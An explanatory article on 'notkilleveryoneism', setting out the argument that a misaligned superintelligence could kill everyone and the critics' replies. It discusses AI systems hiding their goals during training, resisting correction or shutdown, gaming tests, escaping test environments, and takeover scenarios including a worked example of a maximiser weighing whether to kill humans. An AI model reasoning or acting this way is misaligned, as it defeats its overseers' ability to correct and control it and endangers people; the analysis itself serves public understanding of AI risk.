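# "Notkilleveryoneism": the case that superintelligence could kill everyone, and the critics who say this misses the point of AI safety

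## What does "notkilleveryoneism" mean and where did the word come from?

"Notkilleveryoneism", often written "AI notkilleveryoneism", is a half-joking name for the effort to stop an artificial intelligence far more capable than people from killing everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, and people around him spread the word in the early 2020s. It also refers to the view that the central risk of AI is a superintelligence killing all humans, and that preventing this needs its own name and priority, apart from work on biased algorithms, privacy or misinformation. A small group firmly holds this view, while many more researchers, some in senior posts at AI companies, think the same outcome is possible but far from certain.

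### Extinction, takeover and disempowerment

A superintelligence is an AI system that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific, economic and military ones. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it surpasses humans only at chess. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. For example, a coding assistant trained to write working programs is misaligned if it learns to rewrite the tests so that broken programs pass, even if nobody is harmed.

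People often conflate three outcomes when they talk about AI catastrophe. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control over the world's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. For example, it would be a takeover if the systems running power grids, banks and armies stopped following commands and nobody could regain control of them. Disempowerment means that humans have permanently lost the ability to steer their own future, though they may still be alive. It could follow a takeover, or it could happen without one if governments and firms handed over one decision after another until they could no longer take any of them back. Extinction is the death of every human, and extinction risk is the chance of it. A plague that killed 99 per cent of humanity would not be extinction, because some 80 million people would survive.

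Existential risk is broader than extinction risk. It also includes the chance of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a world tyranny that could never fall would count even if its subjects lived long lives. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, distinguished between these outcomes when it set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence in 2023. Its announcement, which *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* goes through line by line, warned of "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".

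Critics of the position use their own terms. "Present harms" are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, use in weapons and loss of work, as when an illustrator loses commissions to an image generator. "AI ethics" is the research community concerned mainly with justice, accountability and present harms. A typical project might measure whether a face-recognition program fails more often on darker skin. The "distraction argument" is the claim that focusing on extinction takes attention, money or political will away from present harms. A senator who spends a hearing on rogue superintelligence, for example, can't use that time to address unfair hiring software. "Extinction framing" means presenting the dangers of AI mainly as the risk that everyone dies, as a campaign poster does if it mentions only human extinction.

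### How the word arose

People who feared extinction from AI had earlier called their work "AI safety" or "alignment", but they came to think that others were using both terms for different problems. "AI safety" had always been broad. *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, an entry on the volunteer-run reference site AISafety.info, notes that the term can also cover self-driving car crashes and harmful text from chatbots. "Alignment" seemed more precise. The AI researcher David Krueger recalls in *Alignment and Safety, part one* that people worried about existential risk adopted it specifically for the problem of keeping a superintelligence from going rogue and killing everyone. Then OpenAI and others began to use it for their work on ordinary language models. In October 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute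 (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, discussed the problem in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, posted under his forum handle, So8res (2022). He preferred "alignment" to "safety", but thought that "alignment" was losing its meaning too and that he might soon need a replacement.

By the following spring he was using one. Soares's technical essay *Deep Deceptiveness*, dated 20 March 2023, opens with "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem" that he believed the leading AI companies had overlooked. MIRI posted the essay on its own website a day later. Soares explained the new word only by putting the old one in brackets after it, so he presumably expected his readers to know it already.

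The first use of "notkilleveryoneism" is hard to trace because the word developed in posts and comment threads, but AISafety.info credits it to "Eliezer Yudkowsky and others". Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, called "AI notkilleveryoneism" a "recent amusing proposal" in a thread headed *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, and linked it to Yudkowsky's complaints about linguistic drift. His comment probably dates from early 2023, since he counts six years from his own adoption of "alignment" in 2017. On 10 May 2023, the blogger Scott Worley titled a post *AI Notkilleveryoneism* without defining the word.

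AISafety.info describes the use of the word as facetious but says it has a serious purpose, because the other terms tend to drift until they cover smaller risks. Its example is a Senate hearing with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Senator Richard Blumenthal read the line back to Altman and suggested that he "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". A name as blunt as "notkilleveryoneism" is appealing because it is harder to mistake for a concern about jobs. The hearing took place in May 2023, when the word was already in use, so it illustrates the grievance but cannot have caused it.

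Christiano liked the new word but rejected the story that a clear term had been stolen. He argued that "alignment" had never meant only that AI doesn't kill everyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had used "value alignment" for matching an AI's goals to the values of the human race, and an early MIRI paper called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", both of which are broader than survival. Christiano thought a community had defined its terms badly and smuggled its own opinions about what matters into the definitions. The person he was arguing with partly conceded the point about definitions, but maintained that talk of alignment on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, had usually been about existential risk, and that teaching a chatbot to follow instructions better was product improvement. If so, the complainants are right about what they had mostly been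 discussing, even though Christiano is right about the written definitions.

### What the position asks for

The name sets a very low standard for success, and Yudkowsky means it literally. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level) will kill everyone. In an item numbered −2, placed before the main list, he writes, "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for proof of safety, a perfect match with human values, or certainty that the AI will spare everyone.

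No engineer in another field would call that safe. Yudkowsky sets the bar there because he thinks current methods lead to an AI that is roughly certain to kill everybody, and that practically all the work is in making that outcome less than certain. He thinks a team that managed this could probably bring the risk under five per cent with only slightly more effort. The standard in item −2 therefore depends on a forecast about engineering, and a reader who doubts the forecast has no reason to be content with the standard.

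Yudkowsky also wants the AGI to be powerful enough to perform what he calls a pivotal act, an action large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop a rival laboratory from causing the catastrophe six months later. His usual example of the power required is an AI that could destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems. He says he doesn't advocate doing this and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power needed.

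Yudkowsky does think the problem can be solved. Item −1 imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. With that book, he thinks, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to an advance in neural networks. Most researchers used to pass signals between layers through a curve called the sigmoid, which works badly when there are many layers. Its replacement, max(*x*, 0), returns a number unchanged if it is positive and zero otherwise. It is simpler and works far better, but researchers took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects the answers to alignment to be similarly simple and slow to find, and expects people not to have them when they first run a system capable of killing everyone. Scientists can ordinarily learn from a failure and try again, but nobody would survive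 this one to do so.

Read literally, item −2 would count an AI takeover that left a few thousand people alive as a success. This hardly matters to Yudkowsky, because he thinks an AI that reliably spares anyone is nearly as hard to build as one that treats people well. But someone who thinks a takeover with survivors is likely could share almost all of his alarm and still find that "not killing everyone" leaves out much of what there is to fear.

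### From a web forum to a mass audience

According to TIME's profile of Yudkowsky, his warnings began more than two decades ago. His audience was small for most of that time but grew quickly in the spring of 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky responded in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which presented the standard of item −2 to general readers. He wrote that the safety he had in mind was "not killing literally everyone" and that achieving it could easily take thirty years. The article came up at a White House press briefing.

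On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability of extinction, doesn't explain how it would happen and proposes no policy, which must have made it easier to sign. Signatories accepted that extinction deserves serious attention, but they did not have to accept the notkilleveryoneist view that it is the central risk of AI.

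The largest audience came on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press). Both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

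Coxon was 27, had studied mathematics and specialised in the first stage of training, in which a model takes in vast amounts of data. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that To Vima republished, that he had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found the safety work there earnest, but had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms humans across many tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety so far, but worried about what competition would do later. He responded to the suspicion that he was advertising the company's product by saying that he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore did not stand to gain from Anthropic's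 share price, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

Coxon's resignation became a scandal because people who had stayed agreed with him. He had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that this was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than ten per cent, and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. But he called the risk from existing models "low", as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reported. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI systems more capable than their supervisors, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human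 extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that senior employees tend to be more worried.

These posts are strong evidence of what some well-placed people think, but much weaker evidence about the danger itself, because the quoted statements give conclusions and hardly any of the reasoning. Axios' editors called the warnings impossible to validate but thought lawmakers should hear them anyway.

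### Firm and milder versions

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the position in its full form. They believe that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to their book on the subject, calls Yudkowsky the AI safety community's "central figure". Christiano holds a milder version, which predicts takeover and treats mass death as a possible consequence but does not assert extinction. He expects that people who build superintelligence without more robust alignment will "permanently lose control of it", and that "most people could die" if that happens, as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

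The same article collects risk estimates that reporters often compare. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has spoken of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures measure different things. Hubinger's has a deadline of ten years and Hinton's, as reported, has none, while Amodei's covers any very bad outcome, including ones that nearly everybody survives. None comes from a calculation that someone else could repeat. Axios observes that people inside a laboratory can use "10 per cent" to mean that they are extremely uncertain, whereas a passenger who heard the same figure from an aircraft maker would get off the plane.

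### The critics

The critics object for different reasons. Some reject the idea of superintelligence itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker, according to a hostile summary in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, holds that intelligence comes in many kinds and is not a single scale on which a machine could surpass us. Barnett and colleagues object that the case for extinction cannot be tested. Others grant that AI systems might take over but doubt that they would then kill everyone. Many researchers in AI ethics argue that talk of extinction is a distraction. The computer scientist Cal Newport accuses the heads of AI companies of misleading the public with talk of catastrophe, which he calls "doom trolling" in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026). And some people who work on safety find the picture too dramatic, like the reader who told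 Soares in the comments under So8res's essay that safety is "an ongoing process that prevents bad outcomes".

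## Why would a system smarter than all humans kill everyone?

The argument that a superintelligence would kill everyone rests on four premises: AI progress will not stop at the human level; a superintelligence will be goal-directed, persistently steering the world towards some outcome; that outcome will not be the one its makers intended; and a superintelligence with the wrong goal will come into conflict with humans, who will not survive. Two texts from 2025 set out this argument for general readers: MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay mostly by Rob Bensinger, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

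Adler points out in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares do not say when superintelligence will arrive, what technique will produce it or how it would kill people. They separate "hard calls" about such details from "easy calls" about the outcome. They compare the problem to predicting a game against Stockfish, a leading chess program, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human opponent without being able to predict its moves.

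### Progress does not stop at the human level

Human brains have limits that computers lack. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, according to MIRI. The width of the birth canal restricted how large human brains could grow, but a company can enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips. MIRI also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch, without studying any human games, and surpassed every human player within three days. AI systems can also help build better AI systems, so progress may accelerate.

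The premise fails if humans are already close to the best possible performance at the tasks that decide who holds power, or if AI stalls near our level for a long time. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) calls the first possibility a lack of "headroom". Noughts and crosses has no headroom, since a careful human never loses. Weather forecasting likely has little, because small errors grow too fast for any machine to predict much further ahead. Grace guesses that most important tasks have a lot. Contests in particular do, since a player gains from each improvement as long as an opponent is still competing.

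MIRI's essay *The Problem* overstates how quickly AI overtakes people. It claims that AI vastly outperforms every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the comments on LessWrong, one reader objected that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and someone defending the essay's basic point conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". Chess programs took decades to get from making legal moves to beating the world champion. The premise that AI will overtake people doesn't depend on the speed, but a slower pace would give people more time to react.

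### Long tasks require goal-directed behaviour

MIRI uses "goal-directed behaviour" to mean only that a system keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. The system need not have desires or feelings. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, has one fixed aim but is completely flexible about how to reach it. If an opponent blocks its plan, it computes another, and it never shows mercy. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long projects in an unpredictable world must work like this, because every plan meets obstacles and the system must replan and carry on to finish. AI companies are deliberately building such systems because customers will pay for them.

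Grace thinks "goal-directed" covers two different things. A maximiser weighs every available action by how far it advances one goal and always takes the best, so nearly everything is useful to it as leverage. Other systems only tend to bring about a result in familiar circumstances. She imagines a household robot that runs on an enormous list of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably without ever searching for strange new ways to make it tidier. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success by surprising means, so they might prefer AI systems that follow the rules too.

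MIRI answers that chatbots which show little goal-directedness are also bad at long projects, and that the two facts are connected. Yudkowsky also has a more theoretical argument. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money. He infers that powerful AI systems will not have such inconsistencies and will maximise a single consistent goal. Joe Carlsmith is very sceptical of this inference in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, which he wrote when he was about to join Anthropic after studying AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He observes that being inconsistent may be only a small disadvantage, and that a person who wants to succeed usually gains more from energy and charisma than from immunity to trick bets.

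The premise is therefore well supported for systems that run long projects unsupervised. But a system can be persistent in MIRI's sense without being a maximiser in Grace's sense, and the later steps of the argument are much stronger for maximisers.

### Intelligence does not settle what a system pursues

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a very intelligent machine could pursue a pointless or cruel goal, though many people expect it to notice that such a goal is not worth pursuing. Their argument rests on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently. *Orthogonality*, a page on their book's companion website, illustrates this with tiny titanium cubes. In the example, someone who has to sell cubes to feed her family could become extremely good at making them, and she would not stop just because cubes are boring. A machine could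 have the same know-how, with calculations about what yields the most cubes driving its actions directly. Getting better at those calculations would give it no reason to do something else. It could pass an ethics exam by working out which answers people consider right, and then go back to making cubes.

The thesis is about what is possible, so it can't be used to predict which goals real training methods will produce, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. It could be true even if intelligent machines strongly tended to turn out kind. It would be false if understanding morality forced any mind to act morally. Carlsmith considered that hope in an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and gave it little weight, because a program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more capable. He found it harder to rule out that intelligent systems might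 converge on cooperation for strategic reasons, but thought it unwise to depend on this when the systems are much more powerful than humans.

### Training may not instil the intended goal

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing goals into them. They start with billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how the system turns an input into an output. An automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly so that good outputs become more likely. According to AI Frontiers, the book compares this to growing a plant, which needs water, soil and sunlight but no knowledge of DNA. The procedure adjusts the weights according to the system's behaviour, and many different inner goals could produce the same good behaviour while circumstances resemble those of training.

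Developers can go wrong in two ways. They may choose a bad goal, such as Grace's example of "maximize company revenue", which serves the company well until the system is powerful enough to raise revenue by blatantly harming society. Or they may choose a good goal and get a system that pursues something else. Researchers call the problem of choosing the right goal outer alignment, and the problem of getting the system to pursue it inner alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental, because the choice of goal makes no difference until developers can get a system to pursue the goal they choose.

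The main reason for expecting inner alignment to fail is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured one simple thing, inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that a creature passes on through its offspring and relatives. Instead of pursuing that, humans came to like sugar and fat, which led them to nourishing food in the ancestral environment. Once they had the technology, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares described this as a small difference in the training environment that became a big one after a technological upgrade. An AI system that learned to earn human approval might, with more power, do so by drugging people until they expressed happiness. Or it might pursue something as unrelated to human welfare as sucralose is to nutrition.

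Carlsmith thinks the analogy breaks down because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have made them care about it. A language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness from vast amounts of human writing early in its training, so later training could direct its motives toward those concepts. Dog breeding may be a closer comparison, since breeders select for gentleness on purpose and mostly get it. A defender of the analogy can reply that no dog has ever become more capable than its breeder, and that the sugar example concerns what happens after a large gain in power.

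Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's related idea that human value is "fragile". Yudkowsky had argued that if an AI's goals left out a single component of human value, such as the dislike of boredom, its ideal future might be one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet image generators that learn from photographs almost never omit the nose. Learning from examples tends to produce small errors, which may be tolerable. Humans already differ in their values, so an AI whose values fell within that range might be no worse in charge than a human stranger.

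Nobody can see a system's goals the way anybody can see a missing nose, which weakens the comparison. A system that understood human values perfectly but pursued something else would give the same answers in training as one that shared them, if those answers served its goals. Grace accepts that such a system could have almost any values, and she is optimistic only if developers don't create one.

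This premise can fail even if training gives an AI imperfect values. Carlsmith would settle for systems that follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of action, as a scrupulous person refuses to tell a lie even to prevent five later ones. Such refusals could hold in the situations that matter even if their inner workings are strange. The known weakness of this approach is that a system pursuing a long-term outcome tends to find the nearest harmful route that its prohibitions do not cover. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he too writes that relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous".

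### Most goals reward survival, resources and freedom from interference

One can predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its goal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system continues to exist, has more resources and meets no interference. Very different final goals therefore lead to the same intermediate ones, which is called instrumental convergence. A machine built to make cubes would make none if someone switched it off or its developers replaced its goal, so both outcomes are equally bad for its current goal. The machine needs no survival instinct to resist either, just as the chess engine Stockfish needs no dislike of its opponent to capture a queen.

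The tendency weakens if the goal is short-term. In Grace's example, a player in a timed chess game has no reason to spend the time building up resources to invest in better chess. People rarely plan a century ahead and might not pay for AI systems that do. But a project that lasts several years is long enough for extra power to be useful, and Carlsmith accepts that people will want AI systems to run such projects. Formal proofs do not settle the matter either. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to theorems about power-seeking, including a theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

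### A worked example: keeping one cauldron full

Limited goals can have the same problem. An essay on the Future of Life Institute's website describes a magic broom that has to fill one cauldron with water. Even when the broom is 99.9 per cent certain that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to raise that probability slightly.

Suppose a superintelligence maximises the probability that the cauldron stays full, and estimates it at 0.999. The other 0.001 is the risk from leaks, faulty sensors and people. The system repairs the leaks and adds sensors, but somebody might still empty the cauldron, switch the system off or build a rival machine that uses the water for something else. If killing every human would raise the probability to 0.9999, a maximiser would do it even though the gain is tiny, because nothing in its goal counts against killing people.

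Whether the system acts on this depends on its chance of winning. Say that after a failed attempt people shut it down, and the cauldron then has an even chance of staying full. An attempt that succeeds with probability *q* yields

0.9999*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*),

which is greater than 0.999 only if *q* is above about 0.998. With these invented numbers, the system would leave people alone unless it was more than 99.8 per cent sure of beating them. This is one of Carlsmith's objections to the book. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat takeover as practically free, so that the slightest benefit is enough to motivate it, and he doubts that this will hold for systems of intermediate ability.

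A machine with a more open-ended goal would accept worse odds. If it could make a thousand times as many cubes after a takeover, and none after a failed attempt, it would gain on average from any attempt with more than one chance in a thousand of success. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have a complicated mixture of preferences, at least one of them open-ended. They also expect a superintelligence to be nearly certain of winning, in which case even the cauldron-keeper would attack.

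### Death as a side effect

MIRI gives three reasons why humans would die. A superintelligence could find other uses for the air, water, food and sunlight that humans depend on, and for the matter in their bodies. Humans are also potential rivals, if only because they could build a second superintelligence with a different goal. Even if they posed no threat, self-copying machinery could give off so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable within months.

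The argument doesn't require the system to be malicious. MIRI compares humanity to crabgrass on a building site, and the book gives the example of orangutans, whose forests people destroy to use the land for other things. The argument doesn't require consciousness either, since a system that felt nothing could still make plans and carry them out. A MIRI representative commenting under *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* called consciousness "a conceptually separate issue from intelligence".

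The premise would fail if the system had a use for people or cared about them even slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little, though some people who expect an AI takeover disagree. MIRI compares humans to horses, many of which were turned into glue once people had cars.

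The premise would also fail if humans could win the conflict. Grace argues that people owe their power less to individual intelligence than to living in a society that stores knowledge. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century. On this view, a machine somewhat smarter than one person is unlikely to out-invent a civilisation.

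MIRI replies by comparing a superintelligence to a small nation of brilliant scientists who never rest and think ten thousand times faster than people, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would slow it down, but a fast thinker can plan each test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and so needs fewer of them. This answers Grace for true superintelligence. It does much less to show that the first systems slightly better than humans could take over, although the book argues that even a machine like a "moderately genius human" would win, because it could copy itself at once while a human adult takes twenty years to raise.

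In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives an example of how a superintelligence might kill everyone. It orders custom proteins over the internet and persuades or bribes someone to mix them. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, whose products spread through the atmosphere into people's blood and then kill everybody at once. He thinks a superintelligence could do at least this much, and expects a real one would find a better method.

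*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, has a slower plot. In one of its two endings, AI systems run the economy for a few years, and most people are satisfied, while the systems secretly pursue their own goals. In 2030 they decide that humans are in the way of their expansion and kill almost all of them with biological weapons. The story illustrates the argument but is not evidence for its premises.

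### Why the first failure might be the last

Developers could learn a great deal from weaker AI systems before they build a dangerous one, but Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the lessons may not carry over. Developers cannot let a system kill people and then train it not to. They have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous and hope that its good behaviour persists once it is strong. Some problems may appear only in a strong system. For example, a system that could never seize power would gain nothing by behaving well until it had the chance. MIRI compares safety tests to watching a candidate for high office play a board game, when they know they are being observed, to judge whether they would abuse power.

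A more capable system is also harder to correct. Instrumental convergence implies that it has a reason to prevent any repair that would replace its goal. Punishment can also teach the wrong lesson. Carlsmith notes that penalising an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect.

He nevertheless doubts that there will be a single moment when everything is at stake. In replies that Soares published in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he warned against imagining a "big red deploy button" that people press with their fingers crossed. He expected developers to release systems in limited settings, see what went wrong and withdraw them. In the same comments, Soares predicted that people would squander any warning from an early AI failure. He cited Covid-19, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and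 predicted that governments would not even ban the riskiest virus experiments afterwards.

Carlsmith thought a sufficiently frightening accident, such as an AI attack that killed fifty million people before anyone got it under control, would lead to research bans and even threats to bomb computing centres. Soares partly agreed, but thought such a case unlikely because few systems would be able to kill fifty million people but unable to kill everyone.

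### Multiplying the premises

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith tried to put numbers on a similar argument. He considered systems that make plans, understand what gaining power would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. He did not assume superintelligence, a sudden leap in ability or a single dominant machine. He estimated the probability of six claims about the years up to 2070, assuming for each that the earlier ones were true. Soares later gave his own quick guesses for the same claims.

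| Claim, given those above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
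| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Multiplying down each column gives the last row. Carlsmith's probability is 52 per cent after two claims, 21 per cent after three and 5.1 per cent after all six. The result is his probability of existential catastrophe through disempowerment, and he did not estimate how many people would die. He called his numbers unstable. Low and high guesses for each claim gave totals of about 1 per cent and 40 per cent. The AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3 per cent and later thought 4 per cent was more accurate.

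In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. His original figure was low partly because he was unsure whether anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070, or want to. A reader who now assumes both, and keeps his other four estimates, gets 9.9 per cent.

### Soares's objection to multiplying

Soares thought 5 per cent far too low, and he blamed both the method and the inputs. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will assign about 50 per cent to each step of an argument. Three steps then give a probability of one in eight, and six give one in sixty-four, whatever the subject. A person can avoid this only by fully assuming that the earlier claims came true before estimating the next one, which is hard to do.

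An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90 per cent chance, and in a careful one, each has a 20 per cent chance. Each step then has a 55 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the three chances as if the steps were independent gives 17 per cent. The true chance of all three happening is the average of 0.9³ and 0.2³, about 37 per cent. If the first step happens, the world is probably careless, so the second step is 77 per cent likely. If both happen, the third is 87 per cent likely.

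Soares also pointed out that the argument can be reversed, so that survival, rather than disaster, requires every step. For example, if humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and the research community is competent, then moderate-sounding probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith and Soares as examples of these two ways of modelling the risk.

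Carlsmith replied that some arguments really do have many independent steps, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He also pointed out that the survival version tacitly assumes humanity needs all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than twenty years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. But he accepted part of the criticism, and said he was considering a higher probability for the step from a trillion dollars of damage to full disempowerment, because the second is more likely in worlds where the first happens.

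The method cannot explain the whole difference, because Soares got 69 per cent from the same six steps and 77 per cent from a three-step version. Most of the gap comes from two rows of the table: whether alignment is much harder than building something that merely looks safe, and whether people could contain the damage once it began. Replacing only those two of Carlsmith's numbers with Soares's raises Carlsmith's result from 5 per cent to 27 per cent.

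The premises about wrong goals and lethal conflict enter the calculation at those points. People who think training mostly works, early failures will be visible and institutions will respond estimate a low probability of catastrophe. The estimate is near one for those who think training reliably produces the wrong goal and a capable system will hide this until it can win. Most of Soares's estimated chance of survival came from the possibility that powerful AI would take longer to arrive than he expected.

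Carlsmith suggested that many of the separate estimates might depend on a single judgement about whether "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". He proposed a two-step version of the argument, in which one first estimates the chance of AGI by 2070, and then the chance that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI are right about what happens next.

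## Can there be a system smarter than all humans, and would it have that much power?

Several well-known critics reject the argument's central idea, that a machine could surpass humans at everything and therefore defeat them. They make three claims that people often conflate: that superintelligence is impossible, that it is far off, and that it would not have decisive power. If it is impossible, the case for extinction fails. If it is only far off, the case still holds, but people have longer to prepare. If it would lack decisive power, it could be as clever as Yudkowsky imagines and still lose a conflict with humans.

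Believers in superintelligence also bundle several claims together. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" in which AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each step combines a view about where AI is heading with one about how fast and how far it will go, so a person can agree about the direction while doubting the timeline.

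### Pinker's objection to a single scale

Steven Pinker was sceptical about AI doomsday in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him on X to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport, and gave his arguments in writing instead. He called most of the doomsday scenarios "preposterous", starting with the one in which a machine built to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

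Pinker's first argument is that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the argument in full before answering it. A chess engine, for example, plays chess better than a translation program but translates worse, and no common measure of the two skills determines which program is smarter. Pinker thinks people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases along a line from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and finally to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He denies that any such line exists.

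Pinker adds that any such system is limited by what it knows about the world, which it can learn only through observation and experiment. A chemist who wants to know whether a new drug damages the liver has to give it to an animal or a person and wait, and greater intelligence wouldn't make the liver respond sooner.

The philosopher Tim Crane also questions the idea of intelligence in an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*. He argues, in part, that having a mind requires being an organism with a point of view, and that AI systems are just computers. He may be right, but a computer with no point of view could still make better plans than people.

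### Alexander's reply

Alexander argues from common sense that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, even if someone can find an obscure sense in which the word "intelligent" is slightly inaccurate. He says GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6 in the same way, and at some point the models will surpass humans. He thinks his case needs nothing more philosophical than this.

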